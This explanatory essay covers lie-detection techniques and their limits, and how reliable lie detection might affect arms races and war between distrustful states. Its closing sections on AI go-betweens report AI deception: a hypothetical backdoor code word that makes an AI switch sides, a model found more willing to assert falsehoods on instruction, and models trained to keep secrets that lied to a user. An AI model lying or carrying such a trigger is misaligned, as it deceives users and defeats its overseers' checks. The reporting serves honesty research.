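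More recently, the European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a system in which a computer-generated border guard questions travellers while software analyses their faces and head movements. According to Suen and colleagues, the method it was based on was only 43 to 54 per cent accurate. The developers adjusted the method, tested the system on 32 volunteers and reported that it recognized about 76 per cent of honest people and 74 per cent of liars. Even if these rates held at a real border, where one traveller in 1,000 might be lying, the system would raise more than 300 false alarms for every liar it flagged.

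### Looking at the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in brain activity. Researchers compare scans of people telling the truth with scans of people lying. In theory, the truth comes to mind first, so a liar has to hold it back, and the scan should show this conflict. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* also describes showing a suspect a picture of the crime scene and looking for signs of recognition, which is closer to the concealed information test.

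Most experiments find more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when people lie or conceal what they know. However, *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, a review article, reports that even similar experiments have not fully reproduced one another's results. The same regions are also active in other demanding tasks, so an honest person choosing her words carefully might show the same brain activity as someone who is lying.

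An average difference between lies and truths is also a poor guide to how often a scan would be right about one person. Suppose that lying raises activity in some brain region by half a standard deviation. Researchers who averaged the results of 100 people would see the difference clearly. But the bell curves for lies and truths would overlap so much that an examiner who used that activity to judge individual answers would be right only about 60 per cent of the time.

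Newer methods combine signals from many brain regions to classify individual scans. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Decoding the processing of lying using functional connectivity MRI*, scanned 32 people who answered questions truthfully, inversely or deceitfully, and searched for patterns in the connections across the whole brain. They knew which answers were lies because participants lied on request. Such an experiment can show that lying on request leaves a pattern in the brain, but not that the same pattern appears when an official who fears exposure tells a lie he has repeated for years.

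An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, is cheaper and more portable. One useful signal is the P300, a wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after a person sees or hears something significant. In a 1991 experiment described by the National Research Council, Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues used it to look for people who had carried out a simulated antisocial act. They correctly classified 12 of 13 guilty people and 13 of 15 innocent ones when participants had reviewed the acts that same day, but only 3 of 8 people when the review and the test took place on different days. The groups were small, but the drop suggests that the test may be less reliable when a suspect is questioned months after a crime.

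### Words, videos and language models

Software can also analyse what people say. Researchers collect some statements they believe to be true and others they believe to be false, and convert the words into numbers, for example by counting details or pronouns. A program then learns which patterns go with lies, and researchers test it on other statements.

The largest review of this work, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), pooled 3,653 models and estimated an accuracy of 74.4 per cent when half the statements are lies. That is much better than unaided human judgment and about as accurate as trained people scoring transcripts by hand. But when 90 per cent of the statements were of one kind, the models' average accuracy was 83.6 per cent, which is lower than the 90 per cent achieved by always guessing the more common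 kind.

The main weakness was the data. Only about one report in eight used fully verifiable statements, and fewer than a quarter of the models were tested on an independent dataset. Those that were lost nearly five percentage points of accuracy on average. Some earlier models did no better than chance when the subject changed, for example from false opinions to false intentions. This is a serious problem for preventing attacks, where the lies that matter are mostly about intentions.

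Researchers often reuse the same few collections, which differ greatly in how real the lies are. The descriptions here come from Loconte and colleagues and from Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*:

| Material | Why people lied | How researchers decided what was true |
|---|---|---|
| Clips from real trials | Defendants and witnesses had their own reasons | The verdict or a later exoneration |
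| Television game shows | To fool the other players | The outcome of the game |
| Descriptions of pictures | Participants chose whether to lie | The picture and the participant's choice |
| Opinions about acquaintances | Researchers asked them to | The participant's real likes and dislikes |
| Hotel reviews | Researchers paid online workers to invent some | Reviews from TripAdvisor counted as genuine |

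The hotel reviews are particularly misleading, because a program can learn to tell TripAdvisor users from paid online workers without learning anything about lying. The trial clips contain lies with real stakes, but juries make mistakes, and a guilty defendant may be telling the truth in a given 28-second clip.

Programs trained on video are also less accurate on unfamiliar material. *DecepGPT* (2026) describes a model that classified 87.8 per cent of the courtroom clips correctly. When its developers trained it on two other collections and tested it on a third, accuracy averaged about 60 per cent.

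Zhu and colleagues ran a competition to encourage models that work across different collections of clips. The best of the 18 teams reached 71 per cent accuracy and the next two about 57. Even 57 per cent overstates how well those two teams detected lies. Their other scores imply that correctly spotted lies made up only 2 or 3 per cent of all the clips, so nearly all their correct answers came from judging truthful clips to be truthful.

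Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, asked four large language models with no special training to judge 700 statements, half of them lies, from five published collections. The models were right 54.6 per cent of the time, almost exactly the human figure. Giving them passages from the research literature on deception made no difference to their accuracy.

The theory in a model's instructions changed the share of statements it classified as truthful, from 32 per cent with one theory to 88 per cent with another. But accuracy varied only between 51 and 59 per cent, so the theories mostly changed the threshold for an accusation without helping the models to separate liars from honest people. Some of the statements came from students who denied having cheated in a trivia game, which is closer to real lying than an invented hotel review. On these, accuracy ranged from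 about 30 to 73 per cent, depending on the theory.

Markowitz and Levine also mention a 2025 experiment in which a language model reached nearly 80 per cent accuracy on the courtroom transcripts but did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. One possible explanation is that the model's training data included the verdicts of famous trials in the collection, such as the murder trial of Jodi Arias.

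None of the four models was among the strongest available in late 2026, and a better model may pick up subtler signs. But if a short written statement contains no trace of the lie, no model can detect it from the text alone. A more capable model could help more by comparing the statement with travel records, bank transfers or satellite pictures. That would be verification rather than lie detection, and it would work equally well on a false statement from a sincere but misinformed official.

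Job interviews provide a rare test with real stakes. Suen and colleagues used a model to analyse the faces and head movements of 121 applicants in Taiwan, who later reported confidentially how much they had embellished or invented. The model's scores correlated with these reports at 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. On videos of 30 other applicants, the correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.72.

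The first figures may have been too high because the researchers cut each interview into overlapping clips before splitting the data at random, so clips of the same person may have been used both to train and to test the model. The lower correlations are still impressive, since professional interviewers did no better than guessing. However, the only evidence that applicants had lied was what they reported in a questionnaire, and a habitual liar may lie there too.

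Even a good detector may lose accuracy when people use it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious AI, which they could accept or change. The researchers randomly gave each person a version that was right 89 per cent of the time or one that was right 54 per cent of the time. On the same index used for the polygraph, the accurate version scored 0.90 alone, but the people using it scored 0.76. With the poor version, people did no better than the AI alone. Participants who rated their own judgment above the AI's tended to change its verdicts more, and people in both groups were especially reluctant to accept a confident accusation.

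### What a convincing test would require

NIST, the US standards agency, has pointed out two gaps in the evidence. Laboratory experiments lack serious stakes, and researchers who study serious lies outside the laboratory seldom know for certain who is lying. A convincing trial would have to fill both gaps. The liars would have to lie by choice and fear being caught. The honest people would also need something to lose, because fear of a false accusation is one of the main causes of false alarms.

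Researchers would have to establish the truth from evidence that the test could not influence, such as documents or a physical search. They would count everyone they tested, including people who never confessed, and fix the threshold before they began. They would need to know the base rate and report sensitivity and false positives separately, so that others could work out how the test would perform on a different group. They would also need to include people who had prepared to beat the test, and repeat it in other places and languages.

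Such a trial would have to be large. If a test caught all 300 liars in a trial, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that it would miss no more than about 1 per cent of similar liars. To be equally confident that it would wrongly flag no more than 0.1 per cent of honest people, they would need to test about 3,000 of them without a false alarm. The median laboratory study in the 2003 review had 48 participants.

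Customs halls might be a good place to test lie detectors. Officers could ask travellers whether they were carrying undeclared goods, record the detector's result without looking at it, and then search bags chosen at random. Smugglers would have real reasons to lie, and the searches would show who had lied and how common lying was. If one traveller in 100 was smuggling something, officers would have to search about 30,000 bags to find 300 liars, which a large airport could manage. But a detector that caught smugglers might still fail with a trained official lying about a secret weapons programme, and researchers are unlikely to find 300 such officials to test.

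## How distrust between rivals leads to disaster

Governments want to know whether foreign officials are lying about weapons partly because countries that would all prefer peace can still arm against each other. Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same ships could raid Germany's coast and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet too, the British feared an invasion.

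Jervis compares the problem to the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, and they all prefer stag to rabbit. But if one man runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who suspects that another will leave therefore has a reason to chase a rabbit himself.

A British army memo from 1903 shows how easily officials can fall into this way of thinking. The memo was about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off, and if both countries did, both would merely waste money. The memo therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

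### The burglar downstairs

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Either might therefore fire in self-defence, fearing that the other is about to do the same.

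Schelling, an economist, used game theory to test whether such fears would feed on each other if both players were rational. He found no gradual spiral. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, an attack by both sides 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking through madness or error, and both know these chances. If the chance is 20 per cent on each side, both do best to hold back. Each can work out that the other will do the same, so neither has anything to fear beyond that 20 per cent chance. If the chance is above 50 per cent on either side, both attack immediately.

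The same spiral occurs when warning systems are unreliable. A radar operator can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull. A government that fears an attack will accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real one, which makes it more likely to start a war by accident. Its rival then has reason to do the same. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 1 per cent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 2 per cent. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 10 per cent.

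Schelling concluded that a country with no plans to attack should want its rival to see this clearly. The country might even pay to improve its rival's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### A safe first strike

The more weapons a victim would have left to fire back, the less tempting it is to attack first. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s because both superpowers had weapons that would survive a surprise attack. Missile submarines were especially useful because an attacker could not find them all.

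In his "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom imagines that submarines are easy to track, that one nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a wide area, and that nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond. The side that struck first might then destroy the other and survive almost unharmed, so the threat of retaliation would no longer protect either side. Fear of being attacked first could lead one government to start a war that neither wanted.

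The danger here comes from ordinary leaders who want to survive, rather than from the few people who wanted destruction for its own sake in the easy nukes case. Even perfect surveillance of a government's own citizens would therefore not remove it. Bostrom thinks that biological weapons, swarms of killer drones or AI might one day create such a situation. He adds that it would be far less alarming between two countries on terms like those between Finland and Sweden.

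### Why rivals fail to make a deal

Fear alone does not explain why governments fight instead of negotiating. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the destructiveness of war. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might miss such a deal.

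The first is the private information problem. Each government knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has reasons to misstate them. If both states are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but a weak state would also claim to be strong to get a better deal, so neither believes the other's claims.

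In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A government can make such warnings more believable by doing something costly, like mobilizing troops, but this can bring war closer.

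The other reason is the commitment problem, where rivals cannot make a deal because one of them will later have reason to break it, even if that side is sincere now. In Fearon's example, each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot.

A large advantage from attacking first can have the same effect on states. Suppose that in the dispute over $100, whoever attacks first has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth $55, so each side needs at least $55 to keep the peace. No split of the $100 can satisfy both, even though neither side has lied or miscalculated. If the attacker's chance were 65 per cent, each side would need only $45 and they could still agree.

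A shift in power can also create a commitment problem. A declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. The rising state can promise to keep its demands modest, but it will have reason to ask for more once it is stronger. Fearon explains the 1991 war over Kuwait partly this way. Control of so much oil would have given Iraq a lot of bargaining power, even though it was never going to invade the United States.

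Lie detection is much better suited to the first problem. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests that reliable lie detectors could let leaders prove how determined they are, which is very hard to show otherwise. For commitment problems, Assadi looks to other remedies, such as having each country deposit money in advance and lose it if it breaks the agreement.

Even a perfect lie detector would not solve every private information problem, because some secrets lose their value when they are shared. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and a plan to exploit them. Russian leaders felt almost certain of victory and refused to compromise, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Fearon points out that Japan could not have explained why it might win without making its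 victory less likely.

### A game of trust

A simple game can show how accurate a test would have to be. Two countries each decide whether to arm or to hold back. These are the payoffs for country A, and country B's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A arms | 3 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt, since each side does best when both show restraint. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average, while arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better for A only if *p* is more than 2/3.

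Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two governments would fail to cooperate in a stag hunt, because they could talk to each other. That is right if both know they are in a stag hunt. But a greedy rival, which would arm no matter what A did, would also claim to be peaceful, so talk doesn't help A tell a greedy rival from a peaceful one.

Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival B is trustworthy, and that only a trustworthy B would show restraint. A therefore arms. Now suppose A can give B's leaders a lie test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they are trustworthy. Out of 100 rivals like B, 40 of the 50 trustworthy ones would pass, and so would 10 of the 50 untrustworthy ones. If B passes, A's estimate of the chance that B is trustworthy rises to 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent, and restraint becomes A's better choice. A test that is right 60 per cent of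 the time would raise the estimate only to 60 per cent, so A would still arm.

A trustworthy B will restrain itself only if it also trusts A. If each country tests the other and keeps the result secret, a trustworthy A has only an 80 per cent chance of passing B's test. The chance that B is both trustworthy and reassured is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, just below the threshold. The two countries would do better to announce the results.

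Testing can also end an existing peace. If A starts out 75 per cent confident that its rival is trustworthy, it will not arm without a test. But one in five trustworthy rivals fails the test, and a failure would lower A's confidence to about 43 per cent and lead it to arm.

### When betrayal costs more

Jervis thinks the security dilemma arises mainly from the harm a state would suffer if another exploited it. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it would have time to react, but Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not safely wait.

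If restraint against an armed rival has a payoff of −10 instead of 0, the expected value of restraint is 14*p* − 10. The threshold for *p* then rises from 2/3 to 12/13, or about 92 per cent, so passing the 80 per cent test is no longer enough. Passing two such tests would raise the belief to 94 per cent, but only if their mistakes were independent. That is unlikely if both tests depend on the same official keeping calm. The test therefore has to be most accurate when the stakes are highest, but real lie tests have not shown nearly this accuracy with trained officials.

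Trust would not prevent arming if we leave out the −10 and set the payoff for arming against a restrained rival at 5, perhaps because the armed country could then dictate terms. A now does better by arming whatever B does (5 rather than 4 if B restrains, and 2 rather than 0 if B arms), so it would arm even if it were certain that B would restrain. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

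Detection can still help if cheating carries a penalty. If a country that arms against a restrained rival has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, and loses 4 if it is, the average payoff from cheating falls from 5 to 3. This restores the original game, in which trust matters.

No world government exists to impose such a penalty, but the rival can impose it by arming in response. Suppose the two countries face this choice every year, and each would arm permanently if it caught the other cheating. A cheater gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Neither country gains overall by cheating if it values each year's payoff at least a third as much as the previous year's. If cheating stays hidden for two years, the required share rises to about 58 per cent, so quick detection makes agreements easier to keep. But as Fearon notes, the threat of retaliation fails if a single betrayal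 could eliminate the victim.

### Iraq's true denial

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its nuclear programme under inspection. Iraq destroyed much of its stock in secret that summer, which later made it hard to prove that the weapons were gone. It also hid its biological weapons programme until 1995. When it declared in December 2002 that it had no banned weapons, the US government did not believe it. American and allied forces invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the team that then searched the country, found no stockpiles.

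This was partly a private information problem, and an unusually awkward one because Saddam Hussein had two audiences. He wanted the United Nations to believe he had disarmed, but he later told an American interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials also thought wrongly trusting him could be disastrous, as in the −10 version of the game.

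A reliable lie detector might have helped the Americans if they had used it on Saddam himself, but it could have misled them if they had used it on his generals, some of whom believed that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction until Saddam told them otherwise shortly before the war. Dobrynin had made the opposite mistake when he sincerely denied that there were missiles in Cuba.

However, the missing information might not have prevented the invasion. UN inspectors had returned in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding stockpiles. They asked for a few more months, but the United States did not wait. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials would probably have wanted to invade even if they had believed his denial.

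The conflict with Iraq also involved a commitment problem. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. If he had answered honestly about his stockpiles, the case for war would have weakened, but an honest answer about his intentions could have strengthened it. To reassure the United States about the future, Iraq would have needed to accept inspections that it could not later end.

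### An exercise that looked like an attack

In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet intelligence had been watching for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, under a programme known as RYAN. Its officers abroad had to report signs such as lights on late in government offices and blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that Moscow demanded alarming reports, so he and his colleagues sent them without believing them.

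During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American general responsible for air force intelligence in Europe, advised against raising his own side's alert level in response. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack, but a secret American review in 1990 concluded that the fear was probably real.

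Perroots may have stopped the kind of spiral Schelling described. RYAN was a very poor warning system because lit windows and blood drives are far more common than nuclear attacks. More reports of such signs would only have added to the alarm. Moscow needed good evidence that Western leaders were not planning to attack, and a trustworthy lie test of President Reagan could have provided it.

But such a test would not have removed all of the Soviet fear. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany that Soviet planners thought could reach important command posts within minutes. Even if Reagan was sincere, the next president might not have shared his intentions and would still have had the missiles.

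### A race to superintelligence

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, to a possible race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost every intellectual task. They argue that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and that each would race only if it expected the other to.

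Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. They assume that the first state to have it would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that governments are rational, well informed, and care more about survival than expansion. If all this is true, they say, a race is extremely dangerous. A rival might attack the project before it succeeded, the developers might lose control of the system, or the few people who controlled it might end democracy at home.

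They illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text and is presumably a slip.) With these payoffs, a country does best to restrain itself if the chance that its rival will do the same is more than 1/9. This fits their view that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

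That low threshold depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers either outcome the worst possible. It therefore races, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence. If it put the chance of losing control at 40 per cent, that threshold would fall to 60 per cent.

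So the case for cooperation depends largely on governments believing that winning the race would itself be very dangerous. A government that expected to win safely would be in the version of the game where the payoff for arming alone is 5, and it would arm even with proof that its rival was not arming. Its leaders might also welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman consider a danger, since they would hold that power.

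The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two problems to the same race. It argues that both create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state reaches superintelligence, and that the commitment problem contributes most. This seems plausible if the advantage is as large as Katzke and Futerman assume. The leading country could sincerely promise not to dominate the others, but once it had superintelligence, nobody could hold it to that promise.

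### When better detection makes war more likely

A government that learns more about its rival's weapons may also learn how to destroy them. Schelling considers a country that has 200 missiles and can deter an attack only if at least 100 of them would survive it. If each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, an enemy that fires 200 will leave about 100 intact. If better tracking raises this chance to 90 per cent, the same attack will leave only about 20, and the country will have lost its deterrent even though neither side has built any new weapons.

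A country whose missiles can be located by a rival could respond by building more, spreading them out or preparing to launch them at the first warning. Preparing to launch at the first warning would make an accidental war more likely. Detection is therefore safer when it shows how many weapons a rival has, or that the rival is not preparing to attack, than when it shows where every weapon is at every moment. But these kinds of information can be hard to separate. Assadi notes that the United States might find it difficult to prove that its nuclear forces could survive an attack without making them easier to destroy.

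Domestic surveillance could also make conflict between states worse. Bostrom warns that the bloodiest wars have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations, and a government that could watch everybody would probably be better at all three. He acknowledges that surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify. But he thinks it equally plausible that stronger domestic surveillance would increase the danger on balance if there is no reliable way to settle international disputes.

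Pervasive surveillance would also make it harder for insiders to reveal what their governments are doing. Gordievsky's reports helped persuade British and American leaders that Soviet fears of an attack were genuine. If the KGB had been able to follow every word and movement of its own officers, it would probably have caught him before he could pass on those reports.

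## What a reliable lie detector could settle

A perfect lie detector would never be wrong about whether a person believes what he is saying. No real technique comes close, but imagining such a device shows which problems would remain even with perfect accuracy. It would judge one statement at a time, as someone makes it. It could not make anyone speak or determine whether the statement is true.

The hope that such a device would bring peace rests on six premises:

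1. Many rivals arm or fight because they cannot believe each other's honest assurances.
2. The people who take the test know the facts and make the decisions.
3. The questions are precise enough that a sincere answer cannot mislead.
4. People with nothing to hide agree to take the test, and both sides trust the device.
5. The intentions it reveals will last long enough to matter.
6. A government that is convinced of its rival's good faith has no other reason to arm.

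If all six conditions hold, a leader could prove that he isn't planning an attack, and officials could prove that they aren't hiding a weapons programme. In July 1914, a reliable lie detector would have shown the German ambassador that Russia's foreign minister meant his warning about Serbia.

Organizations could also use a reliable lie detector to exclude people who mean harm. Among the 10,000 employees in the National Research Council's example, it would find all ten spies and flag nobody else. If it wrongly flagged just one loyal employee in 1,000, about half the people it flagged would be innocent.

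### Lie detectors in many hands

Some enthusiasts expect the biggest benefits to come from decentralized lie detection, with cheap, widely owned devices. A company, a charity or a circle of friends could test newcomers before trusting them. Honest people now put a lot of effort into guarding against the few who would exploit them, and groups that no longer had to do this might do much better than others. Wide ownership would also prevent a government from monopolizing lie detection.

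Critics reply that witch-hunts can start without a dictator. Employers could test their staff every month for enthusiasm about the company, and couples could interrogate each other about passing thoughts. The device would also predict ordinary misconduct poorly, since many people who steal from a friend had no earlier intention of doing so.

Decentralized lie detection could also make some catastrophes harder to prevent, because a group like Aum Shinrikyo could own a detector. A cult that could ask every member "Have you spoken to the police?" would be almost impossible to infiltrate, so the police would lose the informants they often rely on. Its leader could also identify the dozen followers who were really willing to kill.

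### People who are sincere but wrong

If governments expected rivals to test their envoys, they would have a stronger reason to keep the envoys as ignorant as Dobrynin was in 1962. A president could also protect himself by telling his generals not to report certain things to him.

An examiner could respond by asking the president whether he had avoided finding out. Testing the people who would have to do the work might be better. Suppose a secret programme employs 100 of a country's 50,000 weapons scientists and engineers. If inspectors tested 1,500 of the 50,000 at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one person who knew about it. This would be a powerful way to find hidden programmes, provided the government gave the inspectors a complete list of its scientists and engineers.

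Self-deception is harder to deal with. A leader who wants a war may persuade himself that the enemy is about to attack, then say sincerely that he would fight only in self-defence. A lie detector might even make self-deception more common, because once rivals can check sincerity, a government does better with a spokesman who believes the convenient story than with one who knows it is false. A ruler who tests his own officials for loyalty creates a similar incentive.

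### Vague questions

"Are your intentions peaceful?" is a poor question, because almost every leader believes their own intentions are peaceful. A sincere answer can also leave out a lot. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, point out that a lie detector scores only assertions, so an AI model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false. People can do the same. *The Erosion of Secrecy Under AI-Enhanced Surveillance* predicts that as lying becomes harder, people who want to mislead will do it by controlling what others pay attention to. For example, a minister could draw attention away from a secret missile project by talking truthfully about his country's weather satellites.

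Examiners would learn more from a narrow question, such as "Has your country, as far as you know, made any plutonium since January?", than from a catch-all one, such as "Are you hiding anything that would worry us?" The honest answer to the catch-all question is nearly always yes, since even a peaceful government hides the positions of its submarines. But narrow questions cover only the dangers the examiner has thought of, which may not include a new kind of weapon.

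### When refusal becomes evidence

A reliable lie detector could reveal hidden weapons even if leaders can refuse to take the test. Suppose that five countries have hidden 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 warheads, and that each could use the device to prove its number. If none of them takes the test, their rivals assume that each has the average, 20. The countries with 0 and 10 then gain by proving that they have fewer. The average among those still refusing rises to 30, so the country with 20 takes the test as well. That raises the average to 35, and the country with 30 does the same. Only the country with 40 still refuses, so its rivals can infer how many it has.

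Nobody has forced the countries to reveal how many warheads they have, but the one with 20, which would have preferred to keep its number secret, now looks worse if it says nothing than if it tells the truth. A voluntary test can become compulsory in practice for job applicants or scientists in the same way.

A refusal to take the test reveals less when more innocent people also refuse. Suppose that 20 out of 100 officials are hiding something and all 20 refuse. If every honest official agrees to take the test, a refusal proves guilt. If 30 per cent of the honest officials refuse on principle, 20 of the 44 who refuse are guilty, or 45 per cent. If 90 per cent of them refuse, the figure is only 22 per cent, barely higher than the 20 per cent among all officials. A strong custom of refusing therefore makes the guilty harder to identify, even as it protects people's privacy.

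Some innocent leaders would have good reasons to refuse a test. Saddam Hussein might have refused a public one in 2002 to keep Iran from learning how weak he was, and Washington would probably have taken his refusal as proof that he was hiding weapons.

The parties can avoid some of this pressure if they agree on silence before anyone has something to hide. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives a formal example with a defender, an attacker and an AI that knows a fact about the defender and can reveal it publicly. The AI's silence is not credible, because once it knows the fact it sometimes has a reason to disclose it. In some such games the defender ends up worse off on average than with no AI. The problem disappears if the AI can commit in advance to revealing nothing. Two governments could similarly agree never to ask about submarines, and a leader who then declined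 to discuss them would give nothing away. But the agreement would have to be hard to break, because a government with good news about its submarines would be tempted to volunteer it.

### Whose machine?

An American machine's finding that the American president was telling the truth would convince nobody in Beijing. A Chinese machine's finding might, but the Americans would worry that the machine recorded more than their president's answer, or that Beijing would announce a failure whatever the result. The side asking the questions needs to know that the machine is accurate, while the side answering needs to know that it will not leak secrets and that the other side cannot falsify the result. If each country used its own machine and the results differed, neither would learn much.

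The two sides could try the device on volunteers who lied about facts that both sides could check. A long run without mistakes would show that the device usually worked, but it would not rule out a hidden switch that the builder meant to use on the day a president took the test.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman discussed the similar problem of how hostile governments could come to trust the same AI adviser. He compared it to checking Windows for secret backdoors. Russian or Chinese experts could stop buying the software if they found one, but they could not be sure of finding them all. An AI might likewise behave perfectly until somebody gave it a code word, and then change sides. Shulman thought sharing the source code and records of how developers built a system would help, but not enough to settle the matter.

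Shulman expects this to become relatively easy once the technology is mature, because each country could then build its own system from textbook knowledge. It is harder earlier, when one country is well ahead. The other country cannot properly judge the leader's model, and the leader does not want to hand the model over because it provides bargaining power. Shulman suggests that the weaker side could use its own models to cross-examine the leader's, since checking an argument can be easier than coming up with it. He thinks this might close part of the gap, perhaps on some of the critical questions.

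A country that could not build a lie detector would be in much the same position, except that a machine's reading contains no argument to check. The country would be better off asking for documents and explanations that its own experts could examine.

### Examining an AI instead of a president

An AI could also act as a go-between. Each government would let it read secret files, and it would answer one agreed question, such as whether either side was preparing an attack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that an AI system could be credibly committed to erasing private information, whereas people cannot forget at will. Examiners could also put the same question to thousands of copies of the AI and study its internal workings, while no president would allow comparable scrutiny. But a government could withhold important files, and the AI would then sincerely give a wrong answer,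 as Dobrynin did.

The governments would also need to know that the go-between was honest. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite*, imagine a "truth serum for AIs" that would reliably make any model truthful to the best of its knowledge. Of the techniques they tested, the best were prompts that encouraged honesty and further training on general anti-deception data.

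Current models are fairly honest, but not reliably enough for a go-between. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, the company's Mythos Preview scored 95.4 per cent for honesty on this test, and its Opus 4.6 scored 90.3 per cent. But Anthropic found that the newer Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. That is a serious weakness in a go-between, because the government or company running it would give it its instructions.

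Researchers have therefore tried to build lie detectors for AI. Some use a second model to read the first one's output, while others use a probe, a small program that looks for signs of lying in the model's internal activity. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models they had instructed to lie. All four tended to do better on more capable models.

They then trained 13 models to keep secrets. One of these wrote in its reasoning that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when it translated her message into French. When she asked, it replied that it had no information about her gender. Three of the detectors, which had earlier reached a balanced accuracy of 81 to 85 per cent, reached only 50 to 65 per cent on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and of honest answers that a detector judges correctly, so guessing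 scores 50 per cent. The fourth detector, a model that read the written reasoning, scored 82 per cent, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had used that same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that existing detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several but cannot support highly confident claims about what a model believes. They also rechecked an earlier probe that reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of lies with a 1 per cent false positive rate. After they corrected an error in how the released code set the threshold, the probe caught 73 per cent.

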